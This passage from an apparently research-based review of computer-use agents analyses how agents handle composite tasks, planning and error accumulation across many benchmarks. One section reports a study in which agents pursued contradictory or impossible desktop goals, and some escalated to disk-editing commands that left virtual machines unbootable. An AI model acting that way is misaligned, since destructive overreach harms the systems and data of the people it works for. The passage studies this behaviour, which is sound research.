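4. It revises the list and gives out the next subtask. When the work calls for reasoning, such as taking two thirds of 300, it uses a general model instead of the phone agent.
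5. Later, it tells the phone agent to "enter 200 in the travel row". The instruction contains the value, so the phone agent doesn't have to remember the rule or the calculation.

With this scheduler, M3A's success rate on 50 tasks in local phone apps rose from 50% to 74%, and UI-TARS's rose from 6% to 46%. M3A's gain is the better estimate of the effect of scheduling, because M3A already used GPT-4o. UI-TARS is a much smaller model, so its gain also reflects access to a stronger model through the scheduler.

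The study measures how much of the lost performance the scheduler recovers:

recovered share = (*a* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

Here *w* is the score on whole tasks, *s* is the score when a person divides them, and *a* is the score with the scheduler. For M3A these are 57%, 80% and 77%, so the scheduler recovers about 88% of the gap. The figure for UI-TARS is less certain because its scores with the scheduler, 50% on concatenation and 73% on context transition, average about 60%, but the published overall score is 49%.

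The scheduler added less than 10% to M3A's cost per step. It worked less well in online apps, where UI-TARS with the scheduler completed 28% of the English tasks and 32% of the Chinese ones. At least 60% of these runs ran out of steps. Clear subtasks can't help much if the agent gets stuck on one, for example because of advertisements or an unfamiliar layout.

### Building composites from typed parts

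People wrote or checked the combinations in CompWoB and UI-NEXUS one by one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *JarvisGUI*, use a method that can generate many more. They describe each atomic task by its inputs and outputs, and give every input and output a type. The invoice task might have these parts:

| Task | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A. Find the invoice | `supplier_name` | `money` |
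| B. Convert to euros | `money` | `euro_amount` |
| C. Apply the spending rule | `euro_amount`, `text_file` | `euro_amount` |
| D. Fill in the spreadsheet | `euro_amount`, `xlsx_file` | `xlsx_file` |
| E. Send a file | `ordinary_file`, `address` | `message` |

An output can fill an input if it has the same type or a more specific one:

τ_out ⪯ τ_in

D produces a spreadsheet, which is a kind of file, so its output can go into E, which takes a file. But a task that needs a spreadsheet can't use just any file.

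The generator starts with a random task, such as D. It picks either D's output or one of its unfilled inputs, looks for another task with a matching type, and connects the two. For example, it might choose C to supply the euro amount, then B to supply C's input. This continues until the workflow reaches a set size or no other task fits. If two connected tasks run on different devices, the generator inserts a file transfer between them. An AI model then rewrites the separate instructions as one continuous request. A run succeeds only if it passes the checks for every task.

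Correct types don't guarantee a sensible workflow. B and C both produce a euro amount, so the generator could connect B directly to D and leave out the spending rule. Finding out whether an agent entered 300 or 200 in the spreadsheet likewise requires checking the value, because both have the same type. Chen, Lu and colleagues give the example of a generated task that required the agent to delete a screenshot and then make a copy of it. To remove such cases, they had an AI judge rate 2,000 generated tasks and kept only those with full marks for realism, coherence and being checkable by a program. The final benchmark has 150 composites. In a manual check of 50 tasks, people judged 92% to be fully correct.

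In the main comparison, the best agent used the model HOLO2 to locate items on the screen and Qwen3-VL-Plus to plan. It completed 42.4% of the atomic tasks but only 8.0% of the composite tasks. Replacing the planner with Kimi K2.6 raised these scores to 48.3% and 11.3%.

| Composite | Subtasks per composite | Expected success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device, dependent subtasks | 2.5 | 12% | 16% |
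| Several devices, independent subtasks | 2.0 | 18% | 6% |
| Several devices, dependent subtasks | 4.3 | 2% | 2% |

*Results for HOLO2 with Qwen3-VL-Plus. The subtask counts follow from the published subtask scores. The expected rate is 42.4% raised to the power of the number of subtasks, which assumes that subtasks succeed or fail independently.*

Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute the 2% score to fragile dependencies between devices. But the composite tasks with those dependencies have more than twice as many subtasks as the independent ones, and an agent with a 42% success rate per subtask would get the same score even if the dependencies caused no failures. They also report that success drops to almost zero for one-device tasks with four or more subtasks, where a 42% success rate per subtask would give about 3%. Dependence alone didn't lower the scores, since the dependent tasks on one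 device had the highest success rate of the three groups.

Only the independent tasks on several devices fell clearly below expectation. Choosing the right device may be part of the problem, because the agent saw three screens at once and sometimes failed to infer, for example, that "C drive" meant the Windows computer. The mix of devices may also contribute. The agent completed 60.7% of atomic tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but only 15.8% on Windows, so the expected rate for a pair with one of each is about 10%. In a group of 50 tasks, the difference between 10% and the agent's 6% is two tasks.

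These results show that the agents can't yet do such workflows, but they are weak evidence of a composition failure, because the agents complete the atomic tasks too unreliably for the composition-gap test described earlier. JarvisGUI's method of building tasks would be more informative with an agent that completed nearly all the atomic tasks.

### Harder combinations in familiar applications

*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark, OSExpert-Eval, with tasks that chain several functions of applications from OSWorld. Of its 30 composite tasks, 24 are in the office suite LibreOffice and 6 are in GIMP, an image editor. Agent S3 with GPT-5, which solved about 78% of the OSWorld tasks at least once in the repeated runs described earlier, completed 8% of the LibreOffice composites. In GIMP it scored 6%, or one success in 18 runs.

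Most of the composites take an expert fewer than ten steps, and the longest takes 14. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives 15 steps as the human average for OSWorld. The counts aren't fully comparable, because the experts had practised the OSExpert tasks, but they make it unlikely that length explains such a large fall. The 30-step limit may have contributed. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that agents take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people, so an agent could run out of steps on the longest tasks.

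A bigger problem is that the benchmark doesn't test each function separately. An agent that fails to combine three GIMP functions may not know one of them. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B completed 27% to 45% of OSWorld tasks in these applications and none of the composite tasks. If a composite task has three parts and the agent completes each 40% of the time, it should succeed in about 6% of runs, so a score of zero isn't surprising.

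OSExpert is a method for learning an application before a user gives the agent a task. The agent works through the menus and tools one branch at a time. After each action, a feedback model decides whether the agent has completed a function, should go further or has made an error. The agent stores each working procedure as a skill, then proposes and practises combinations of these skills. During a task, a small model writes a complete plan from what the agent has learned, and the agent follows it.

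With these skills, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose from zero to 29% on the LibreOffice composite tasks and 33% (two of six) on the GIMP ones. On ordinary OSWorld tasks in the same applications, it gained at most about 4 points. Procedural knowledge therefore seems to help most when a task combines several functions.

The experiment doesn't show why the skills help. The agent may have learned functions it didn't know, benefited from the ready-made plan, or practised a combination close to one in the test. Liu, Wang and colleagues also limited exploration of the large applications to areas relevant to the later tasks, which may have made the skills look more useful than they are in general. Comparing agents that have only the single-function skills with agents that also have the practised combinations would help separate these explanations.

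### Current models across six platforms

*OS-Omni* gives results for much newer models. Its first version has 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 workflows that use both a desktop computer and an Android phone. People take an average of 67.5 steps per task. All the agents in the main comparison work from screenshots.

| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
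|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and Android phone | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |

All three models beat people on Linux but trail them badly on macOS and iOS. Task length is unlikely to explain the gap, because Shen and colleagues adjusted the tasks so that people would need similar numbers of steps on each platform, and people's success rates are also fairly even. A model that can update a calendar through a desktop dialog may struggle to do the same on an iPhone, where the date is set with spinning wheels.

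The gap between platforms is not necessarily a composition failure. The tasks differ from one platform to another, so the results don't show that a model can do a particular job on Linux but not on iOS. Some of the gap could also come from poor grounding or from the harness, which sends clicks through different software on each platform.

The workflows that join a desktop and a phone test composition more directly. The agent edits or builds a file on the phone, moves it to the computer, uses it in LibreOffice and sends results back to the phone. Half of the workflows use Linux and half use Windows. A rough expected rate treats each workflow as one desktop task plus one phone task. For Claude Opus 5.5, this gives

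½ (0.854 × 0.813) + ½ (0.625 × 0.813) ≈ 60%

Opus actually completed 83%. The same calculation gives 60% for GPT-6 Astra, which completed 58%, and 51% for Gemini 4 Argon, which completed 50%. By this estimate, none of the three has a noticeable composition gap.

This result calls for caution because the single-platform tasks are not the actual parts of these workflows, and the workflows allow up to 650 steps while single-platform tasks allow 300. There are also only 12 workflows, so one success changes the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Even so, these results look very different from those of the prompted agents in CompWoB, where doubling the task length cut the success rate by about three quarters.

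Shen and colleagues consider work across several applications harder than work in one. They describe agents that lose copied information when changing windows, or that finish most of the work but leave out a calendar event or a message. However, their main results group tasks by platform, which mixes the 53 workflows that cross applications with simpler tasks. The results therefore don't show how much of the failure comes from moving between applications.

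AutomationBench, Zapier's simulated company, can't be used to estimate the composition gap either, because its pass rates also depend on tool search, business rules and distractions.

### Which features make combining harder

A tester could look for the effect of each feature by changing the invoice task while keeping the number of actions almost the same.

| Feature | Easier version | Harder version |
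|---|---|---|
| Passing a value | The instruction repeats the converted amount when the agent needs it | The agent must carry the amount over itself |
| Changing its format | The tool returns "300.00", which the spreadsheet accepts | The tool returns "EUR 300,00", which the spreadsheet stores as text |
| A condition across subtasks | Enter two thirds of any travel invoice | Enter two thirds of any travel invoice if stationery cost less than 100 euros |
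| Instructions out of order | "Read the rule, then fill in the spreadsheet" | "Fill in the spreadsheet, after reading the rule" |
| An unfamiliar pairing | The agent has often used this tool with this spreadsheet program | The agent knows both but has never used them together |

The evidence is strongest that out-of-order instructions cause failures, since CompWoB changed almost nothing else. But the agents in that experiment date from 2023, and current models may interpret "after" much more reliably. This would be easy to test by rewording the instruction.

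The best evidence that agents have difficulty passing a value from one part of a task to another is the extra benefit of dividing context-transition tasks in UI-NEXUS. Dividing a task kept the total amount of work the same but shortened the agent's history, which could also explain the benefit. A tester could separate the two explanations by giving the agent the whole task with its full history and repeating the needed value at the right moment. If that helped as much as dividing the task, the difficulty would lie in passing the value, not in the length of the history.

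There is much less evidence about changing a value's format. JarvisGUI connects an output only to an input that can accept it, so it leaves out most cases in which the agent would have to convert a value. Shen and colleagues list errors in which the work looked right on the screen but the agent hadn't saved it in the required form. But these include cases where the agent didn't save at all, which can happen in a task with only one application.

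Conditions that span subtasks seem to cause failures, but it is hard to rule out task length as the cause. UI-NEXUS reports that specialised phone models such as UI-TARS handle conditional branches poorly. Its comparison of whole and divided tasks leaves out the deep-dive type, where such conditions would matter most. In the *SkillHorizon* social-media campaigns described earlier, the rejection rate rose with task size, and rules about earlier steps caused many of the rejections. But larger tasks had both more rules to satisfy and more work to keep track of.

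Unfamiliar pairings are closest to what Lake and Baroni tested, and their results suggest that familiarity is a matter of degree. When the training data contained 8 different combinations with "jump", the network translated 38.3% of the remaining ones correctly, compared with 88.4% when it contained 32. The test commands had not become longer, so the improvement came from training on more combinations with the word.

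This test is much harder to run on a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what it was trained on. A workflow that joins LibreOffice to an Android phone may be new to GPT-6 Astra, or the model may have been trained on hundreds like it. Of those in these studies, the fine-tuned agents in CompWoB come closest to Lake and Baroni's conditions, since they were trained only on demonstrations of the single tasks.

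Researchers can build new software to test agents on programs they haven't seen. Liu, Wang and colleagues made a text editor called MiniWord, with familiar functions but unusual icons and layout. No agent scored above 6% in it without exploring it first, and OSExpert reached 37% after exploration. The agents may have failed to recognise the buttons rather than to combine the functions. OS-Omni also includes 18 purpose-built applications, which 180 of its 300 tasks use. The best models still completed about two thirds of all 300 tasks, so new software alone doesn't prevent current agents from succeeding. But many of these applications imitate common shops, banks and social networks, so they are less unfamiliar to the models.

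## Planning the steps before acting

The reversed instructions in CompWoB named every step, but not in the order the agent had to perform them. In many tasks, the agent has to work out both the steps and their order itself, and a mistake in that plan can make the run fail even if the agent performs each step correctly.

### The invoice task as a planning problem

A planning problem consists of the possible states of the world, a starting state, the available actions, a goal, and any constraints. Each action *a* has preconditions, written pre(*a*), and effects, which change the state. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ takes the computer from the starting state *s*₀ through to *s*ₙ. It is valid if

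- pre(*a*ₖ) holds in *s*ₖ₋₁ for every step *k*,
- *s*ₙ satisfies the goal, and
- no step breaks a constraint.

The invoice task has these actions:

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoices | The mailbox is open | The agent knows the three totals |
| Convert the totals | The agent knows the totals and currencies | The agent knows the amounts in euros |
| Fill in the rows | The agent knows the amounts in euros | The spreadsheet contains 90, 180 and 300 |
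| Read the rule | The shared folder is open | The agent knows the rule |
| Correct the rows | The rows are full and the agent knows the rule | The travel row contains 200 |
| Send the spreadsheet | The spreadsheet exists | The manager has it for good |

The goal is for the manager to have the spreadsheet, and the constraint is that every entry follows the spending rule. The mail program will send the spreadsheet even if some entries break the rule.

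Suppose the agent always takes the step that seems most sensible at the moment. Once it has filled in the rows, it can send the spreadsheet or open the shared folder. Sending seems more sensible because it completes the last job on the agent's list, while reading a document changes nothing in the spreadsheet or the mailbox. So the agent sends the spreadsheet, and after that no sequence of actions leads to a valid result. It can avoid this by working backwards from the goal. It may send only correct rows, and it needs to know the rule to correct them, so it must read the rule first.

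The rule's contents are unknown at the start, so a good plan for this task includes a step solely to gather information.

### The same office work with and without the steps

A tester could measure how much trouble planning causes by giving an agent each task twice, once with the steps and once without. *WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this, presenting each of its 341 workflows on ServiceNow, a business platform, in two ways. At level 2 (L2), a message lists the steps. At level 3 (L3), the agent gets a ticket, as an employee would, and can look up instructions in the company's knowledge base. Level 1 (L1) is the older WorkArena benchmark of single-skill tasks, such as filling in one form.

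One workflow is to clean up duplicate expense claims. The L2 message tells the agent to open the list of expense lines, filter it by a given code, and delete all but one of the duplicates. The L3 message says only to complete the task. A ticket on the screen refers to an article with the rules for managing expenses, and the agent has to find the article, remember the rules and turn them into steps.

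| | L1: single skills | L2: steps given | L3: ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 42.7% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 2026 | 79.7% | 41.6% | – |

Having to work out the steps does not seem to have lowered people's success rate. Fifteen volunteers, most with little or no experience of ServiceNow, completed 46 of 49 tasks at each level. GPT-4o completed seven fewer tasks out of 235 at L3 than at L2, but it completed few even when given the steps, so its result is weak evidence about planning.

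The two levels also differ in more than planning, since an L3 agent has to search for an article and remember what it read. A closer comparison would use the ticket and the article in both versions but write out the steps in only one.

The Gemini scores come from Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, who tested L1 and L2. The fall between those levels is not clear evidence of bad planning, because L2 tasks chain several simple ones. If each part succeeded independently 79.7% of the time, a chain of four would succeed in

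0.797⁴ ≈ 40%

of runs, almost exactly the observed rate. One of the workflows, setting up a new employee, has five parts. The same calculation gives chains of about three to four parts for the smaller models that Lù and Reddy tested. But a model that completes 41.6% of L2 tasks has room to fall, so running it on L3 would now be a useful test.

### Planning with no screen to operate

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on planning alone, without a screen. Each case contains a request, sometimes with images or video, and a list of tools. In 1,109 cases, the model writes the whole plan in advance, including every tool call. In another 900, it receives the first part of a run, including the tools' outputs, and chooses the next one to three actions. An AI judge compares the plan with a reference solution but accepts a different approach if it would work.

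| Model | Whole plan correct | Next steps correct | Whole plans that break a constraint | Whole plans with a logic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 16.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 24.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 66.6% | 28.0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 43.7% | 36.4% |

*Logic errors include steps in the wrong order and missing prerequisites. One plan can contain several errors.*

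GPT-5 got a quarter of its whole plans wrong, and missed clicks can't explain the errors because the test involved no clicking. All 12 models did worse on whole plans than on next steps, and a gap remained when Sun and colleagues used the same 300 cases for both. Some of the gap must come from length, since a whole plan has more steps to get wrong. A model that chooses only the next steps also sees what the tools have returned so far.

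A further experiment tested whether better plans improve performance. On 200 tasks from tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, models acted without a plan, with their own first plan, or with a version they had rewritten after Gemini 3 Pro criticised it.

| Model | Correct plans, first → revised | Reward, no plan | Reward, first plan | Reward, revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
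| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Revision nearly doubled the share of correct plans but raised the average reward by only 0.03 to 0.07. Bad plans therefore cause some failures, but agents often recover from a flawed plan, and they also make errors while following a correct one. The gain may come partly from the critic being a stronger model than the three it advised, although Sun and colleagues instructed it not to reveal hidden information about the solution.

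Models can also review their own plans. When Qwen3-VL-235B checked its plans against a list of common error types, its share of correct whole plans rose from 29% to 58%. Without the list, it rose only to 35%. Reviewing its choice of next steps lowered its accuracy from 78% to 74% with the list and to 67% without it. Sun and colleagues found that extra reflection on a short decision can lead a model to change a correct choice.

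### Replanning after every subgoal

*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between a manager that plans and a worker that acts, much as AGENT-NEXUS does. On the invoice task, the manager might start with four subgoals: find the invoices, convert the totals, fill in the spreadsheet and send it. Each time the worker reports success or failure, the manager uses the new screen to revise the remaining subgoals.

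This gives the manager three chances to detect the missing step before the worker sends anything. An agent that replans only after a failure would have no such chance, because the finding, converting and filling-in steps all succeed.

Agashe and colleagues compared the two approaches on 65 OSWorld tasks. Replanning after every subgoal raised the success rate by 4.6 percentage points (three tasks) with a budget of 15 steps and by 6.2 points (four tasks) with a budget of 50. Replanning this often plausibly helps, but the test was too small to show by how much. Even with this method, bad plans were the most common cause of failure in the runs the team analysed, typically because the manager had inaccurate information about a subtask or misjudged what the task required.

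Agent S2's best OSWorld score was 34.5%, far below what current agents reach on such tasks. Newer models may already reconsider their plans without a separate manager, in which case Agent S2's method would help them less.

### Predicting the result before acting

Replanning comes too late if the agent has already sent the message. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe WebDreamer, a system that tries to foresee the result of each action:

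1. The agent proposes several actions and drops any that look irrelevant.
2. A language model describes in words how the page would change after each one.
3. A model scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The system averages several predictions and scores.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again.

In the invoice task, the prediction for sending might be "the manager receives a spreadsheet that may break the spending rule", which should score 0. Opening the shared folder would score 0.5, so the agent would read the rule. The method works only when the prediction includes the relevant details. If it left out the rule and were just "the manager receives the finished spreadsheet", sending would score 1 and the agent would send the spreadsheet without checking the rule.

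The main alternative is tree search, in which the agent actually tries actions and goes back if they turn out badly. Test websites can be reset, but an agent on a live site can't undo an order or an account deletion.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | – | – |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o predicts | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
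| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B predicts | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B predicts | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

*Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after training on 3.1 million examples of how web pages change.*

Tree search did slightly better where it was possible, but it was much slower. A shopping task took 786 seconds with tree search, 179 with WebDreamer and 88 with no lookahead.

The quality of the predictions matters, because the untrained small model gave no benefit on two of the three benchmarks. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the model score the candidate actions directly, it did only a little better than with no lookahead, so most of the gain came from predicting results.

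WebDreamer worked best when it predicted one step ahead, and less well with two or three. The model tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, which made every path look promising. WebDreamer might therefore stop an agent from sending the wrong spreadsheet, but it is less suited to choices that cause harm only several steps later.

These scores are old too. Gemini 3 Pro reached 49.0% on VisualWebArena in Lù and Reddy's tests, and Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard lists the SeeAct agent with GPT-5 at 42.33%. The task samples differ from Gu and colleagues', but the gains from a newer model look at least as large as those from lookahead.

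### Comparing the value of possible calls

Li, Zhang and colleagues replace the description of the result with a number. Their system, CITA, is the one whose results on choosing tools appeared earlier. It estimates the value of making call *a* in situation *s*:

*V*(*s*, *a*) = P(the task eventually succeeds | *s*, *a*)

It also estimates its confidence *c* in that value, and the agent makes the call with the highest *V* × *c*. Suppose sending the spreadsheet has a value of 0.10 with confidence 0.9, and opening the rule has a value of 0.70 with confidence 0.8. The scores are 0.09 and 0.56, so the agent opens the rule.

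The difficulty is in the training. A recorded run shows what happened after the call that the agent made, but not what would have happened after another. CITA gets its comparisons from three sources:

- **Recorded runs** that reached similar situations and then used different tools.
- **A language model** that imagines how the task would continue after each of two calls, and judges whether it would succeed.
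- **A simulator** based on which tools tend to follow which. It gives each tool a probability of success and each transition a reliability, then multiplies them along a path. Two tools with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, joined by a transition with a reliability of 0.95, have a value of about 0.68.

Li, Zhang and colleagues removed one part at a time:

| Version | Task success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 49.7% |
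| No confidence estimate | 45.7% |
| No reward based on estimated values | 44.4% |
| No comparisons from a language model | 43.9% |
| No guidance while generating runs | 43.7% |
| No training on the difference between two calls | 41.9% |
| No comparisons from the simulator | 38.6% |

*Averages over three benchmarks and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.*

The simulator contributed the most, although it never runs a real tool. Training on the difference between two calls also contributed more than most other parts, which supports the idea that an agent should compare its options instead of rating each one separately.

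The absolute success rates call for caution because GPT-4o judged them by reading the runs. CITA scored 47.8% on Toolathlon with a 7-billion-parameter model. Li, Zhao and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark, checked the final state of the applications instead, and the best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored below 40%. The small model is unlikely to be the better agent, so probably either the judge was more lenient or the tasks were easier.

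Comparisons within the study are safer because the same judge scored every method. CITA averaged 49.7% and WebDreamer 35.1%. But WebDreamer depends on good predictions, so it would have been at a disadvantage if its predictions came from models this small.

### What makes a task hard to plan

**Interacting constraints** can make the best single choice part of a bad plan. In some WorkArena++ tasks, the agent picks investments within a budget. Suppose the budget is 100 euros. One investment costs 60 and returns 90, and two others each cost 50 and return 70. The first has the highest return, both in total and per euro, but it leaves too little money for either of the others. The two smaller ones together return 140. Other tasks require a schedule that accounts for each job's urgency, duration and overlap with other jobs. GPT-4o solved none of the 44 planning tasks at L2, so having a list of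 steps did not remove the need to work out such a solution.

Sun and colleagues found that 16% to 50% of whole plans broke a constraint, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 20% of next-step choices. This fits the idea that constraints are harder to meet when they apply to many steps together. A direct test would keep the number of steps and constraints the same and change only whether the constraints affect each other.

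Irrelevant tools also make whole plans less accurate. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten plausible but useless tools, GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy on next steps fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Whole plans probably suffered more because a model planning in advance has more chances to pick a wrong tool and gets no feedback to reveal the mistake. Several weaker models' scores barely changed, perhaps because so many of their plans were already wrong.

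A plan that looks complete can fail because of **hidden preconditions**. In WorkArena++, some agents began an L3 task by trying to edit locked ticket fields. Others got stuck because the information they needed was under a tab they never opened. The read-only spreadsheet in the invoice task is another example. An agent can't plan for it in detail, but it can open the spreadsheet early and find out before doing the rest of the work.

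**Information that appears late** calls for a change of plan. In one test by Sun and colleagues, an important tool returned an error and a suitable substitute was available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4o. The spending rule is different because the agent could have read it from the start. Messages that change a task midway are a third case, since an agent can't find them by searching early.

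**Irreversible actions** make all these mistakes more serious. None of these studies isolates the effect, but it would be easy to build two versions of the invoice task that differ only in whether the mail program sends messages at once or holds them for review.

### Goals that cannot be met

Sometimes no valid plan exists and the agent should stop. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise this. Its benchmark has 90 desktop tasks, 30 of which have contradictory or impossible goals. One task is to protect confidential files by giving everybody full access to them. Another is to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, an area of disk that the computer uses as extra memory.

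On average, the nine models pursued such goals in 87.4% of tasks and fully carried out the unwanted actions in 28.9%. The completion rate is lower partly because nearly half of these tasks are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4 pursued such goals least often, in 70.0% of tasks, while GPT-5 did so in 96.6%.

An agent that attempts an impossible task can still do damage. After failing to create the partition through the graphical interface, some agents turned to commands that edit the disk directly, and in some runs the virtual machine could no longer start. In another task, agents opened an image and selected the crop tool before noticing that the requested width and height were negative. They had the dimensions from the start and could have checked them without taking any action.

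Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. Not every case is a failure to plan, either. Some agents justified an action only by saying that the user had asked for it, and others reasoned correctly and then acted differently.

Prompting helped somewhat. Across all 90 tasks, which also cover harmful contexts and ambiguous requests, the average rate of pursuit was 80.8%. It fell to 65.2% with a prompt to consider safety, feasibility and context, and to 61.4% with one to pause and reflect before each action.

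Models seem better at rejecting impossible tasks when their only job is to plan. Sun and colleagues included 400 unsolvable cases, and GPT-5 rejected 80% of those with contradictory constraints but only 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 72% and 19%, respectively. A contradiction is visible in the request, but a model has to notice for itself that a fact is missing, and it may invent it instead.

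GPT-5's 80% is hard to reconcile with its near-total failure to stop in the desktop tasks, though the two sets of tasks differ, so the contrast is only suggestive. Researchers could give GPT-5 the desktop requests and ask it for a plan, with no computer to operate. That would show whether it overlooks the contradiction or notices it and carries on once it can act.

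## How errors build up over many steps

An agent with a correct plan still has to carry it out, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. The agent that forgot the travel row had a good plan and completed about ninety actions before it skipped one. Even a low error rate per step can make most long tasks fail unless the agent notices and fixes its mistakes.

### A small error rate over a long task

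Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. Two steps then succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *H* steps with probability

P(success) = *p*ᴴ

Setting this to one half gives the length at which the agent has even odds:

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 300 steps | Even odds at |
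|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 693 steps |

The last two agents differ only modestly on a ten-step test, but at 300 steps one nearly always fails and the other usually succeeds. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue from this formula that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. Once per-step accuracy is high, a small further gain greatly increases the length of task an agent can finish.

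An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 5% of 300-step tasks, even if it is as accurate at the last step as at the first. To show that long runs make the agent less accurate, a tester has to find a steeper drop than *p*ᴴ predicts.

### Adding recovery

Real agents can fix some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, its effective accuracy per step is

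*p* + (1 − *p*) *r*

If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999. Its chance of completing a 300-step task rises from 5% to 74%, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

But an agent can't repair an error it doesn't notice. If it notices only half its errors and repairs all of those, its success rate over 300 steps rises to just 22%. In the invoice task, the agent doesn't notice the wrong currency code because the tool accepts it without warning.

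In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read 63 failed runs and concluded that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked. Agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback, which is also where errors are hardest to notice.

### Carrying out a plan that somebody else supplies

Ordinary computer tasks make it hard to tell whether an agent's accuracy stays constant from step to step, because the agent may also fail for lack of a plan or knowledge. Sinha and colleagues gave language models both, so the models only had to carry out the steps. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan was a sequence of words, with one or more given on each turn. The model looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.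 If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, and the model receives them on successive turns, the correct totals are 12 and then 7.

Sinha and colleagues first tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

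The study also scored each update separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. This score fell as the run went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

Accuracy could have fallen because the growing conversation made the task harder, or because the models' earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the conversation reduced accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

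Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after many mistakes another mistake looks likely.

Larger models could keep going for more turns. With a correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. Reasoning before each answer removed this effect of earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were right. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

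For models without reasoning, deleting earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, but telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve it. Deleting turns is riskier for a computer-use agent, which may later need a fact from those turns.

Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. Without it, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. The study then measured how many steps leading models with reasoning could complete at least 80% of the time.

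| Model | Steps in one turn | Accuracy per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

*The last column solves* p*ᴴ = 0.8 for* p*.*

GPT-5 could do 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracy differs by less than 0.2 percentage points.

This test is much narrower than operating a computer. An agent can look at a spreadsheet cell again, whereas these models had only their own record of the total. The measure of whole-task success also gave no credit for correcting a mistake later. Each step combines looking up a number with adding it, and the models did much better at either operation alone, so the test removes planning but doesn't fully separate execution from combining skills.

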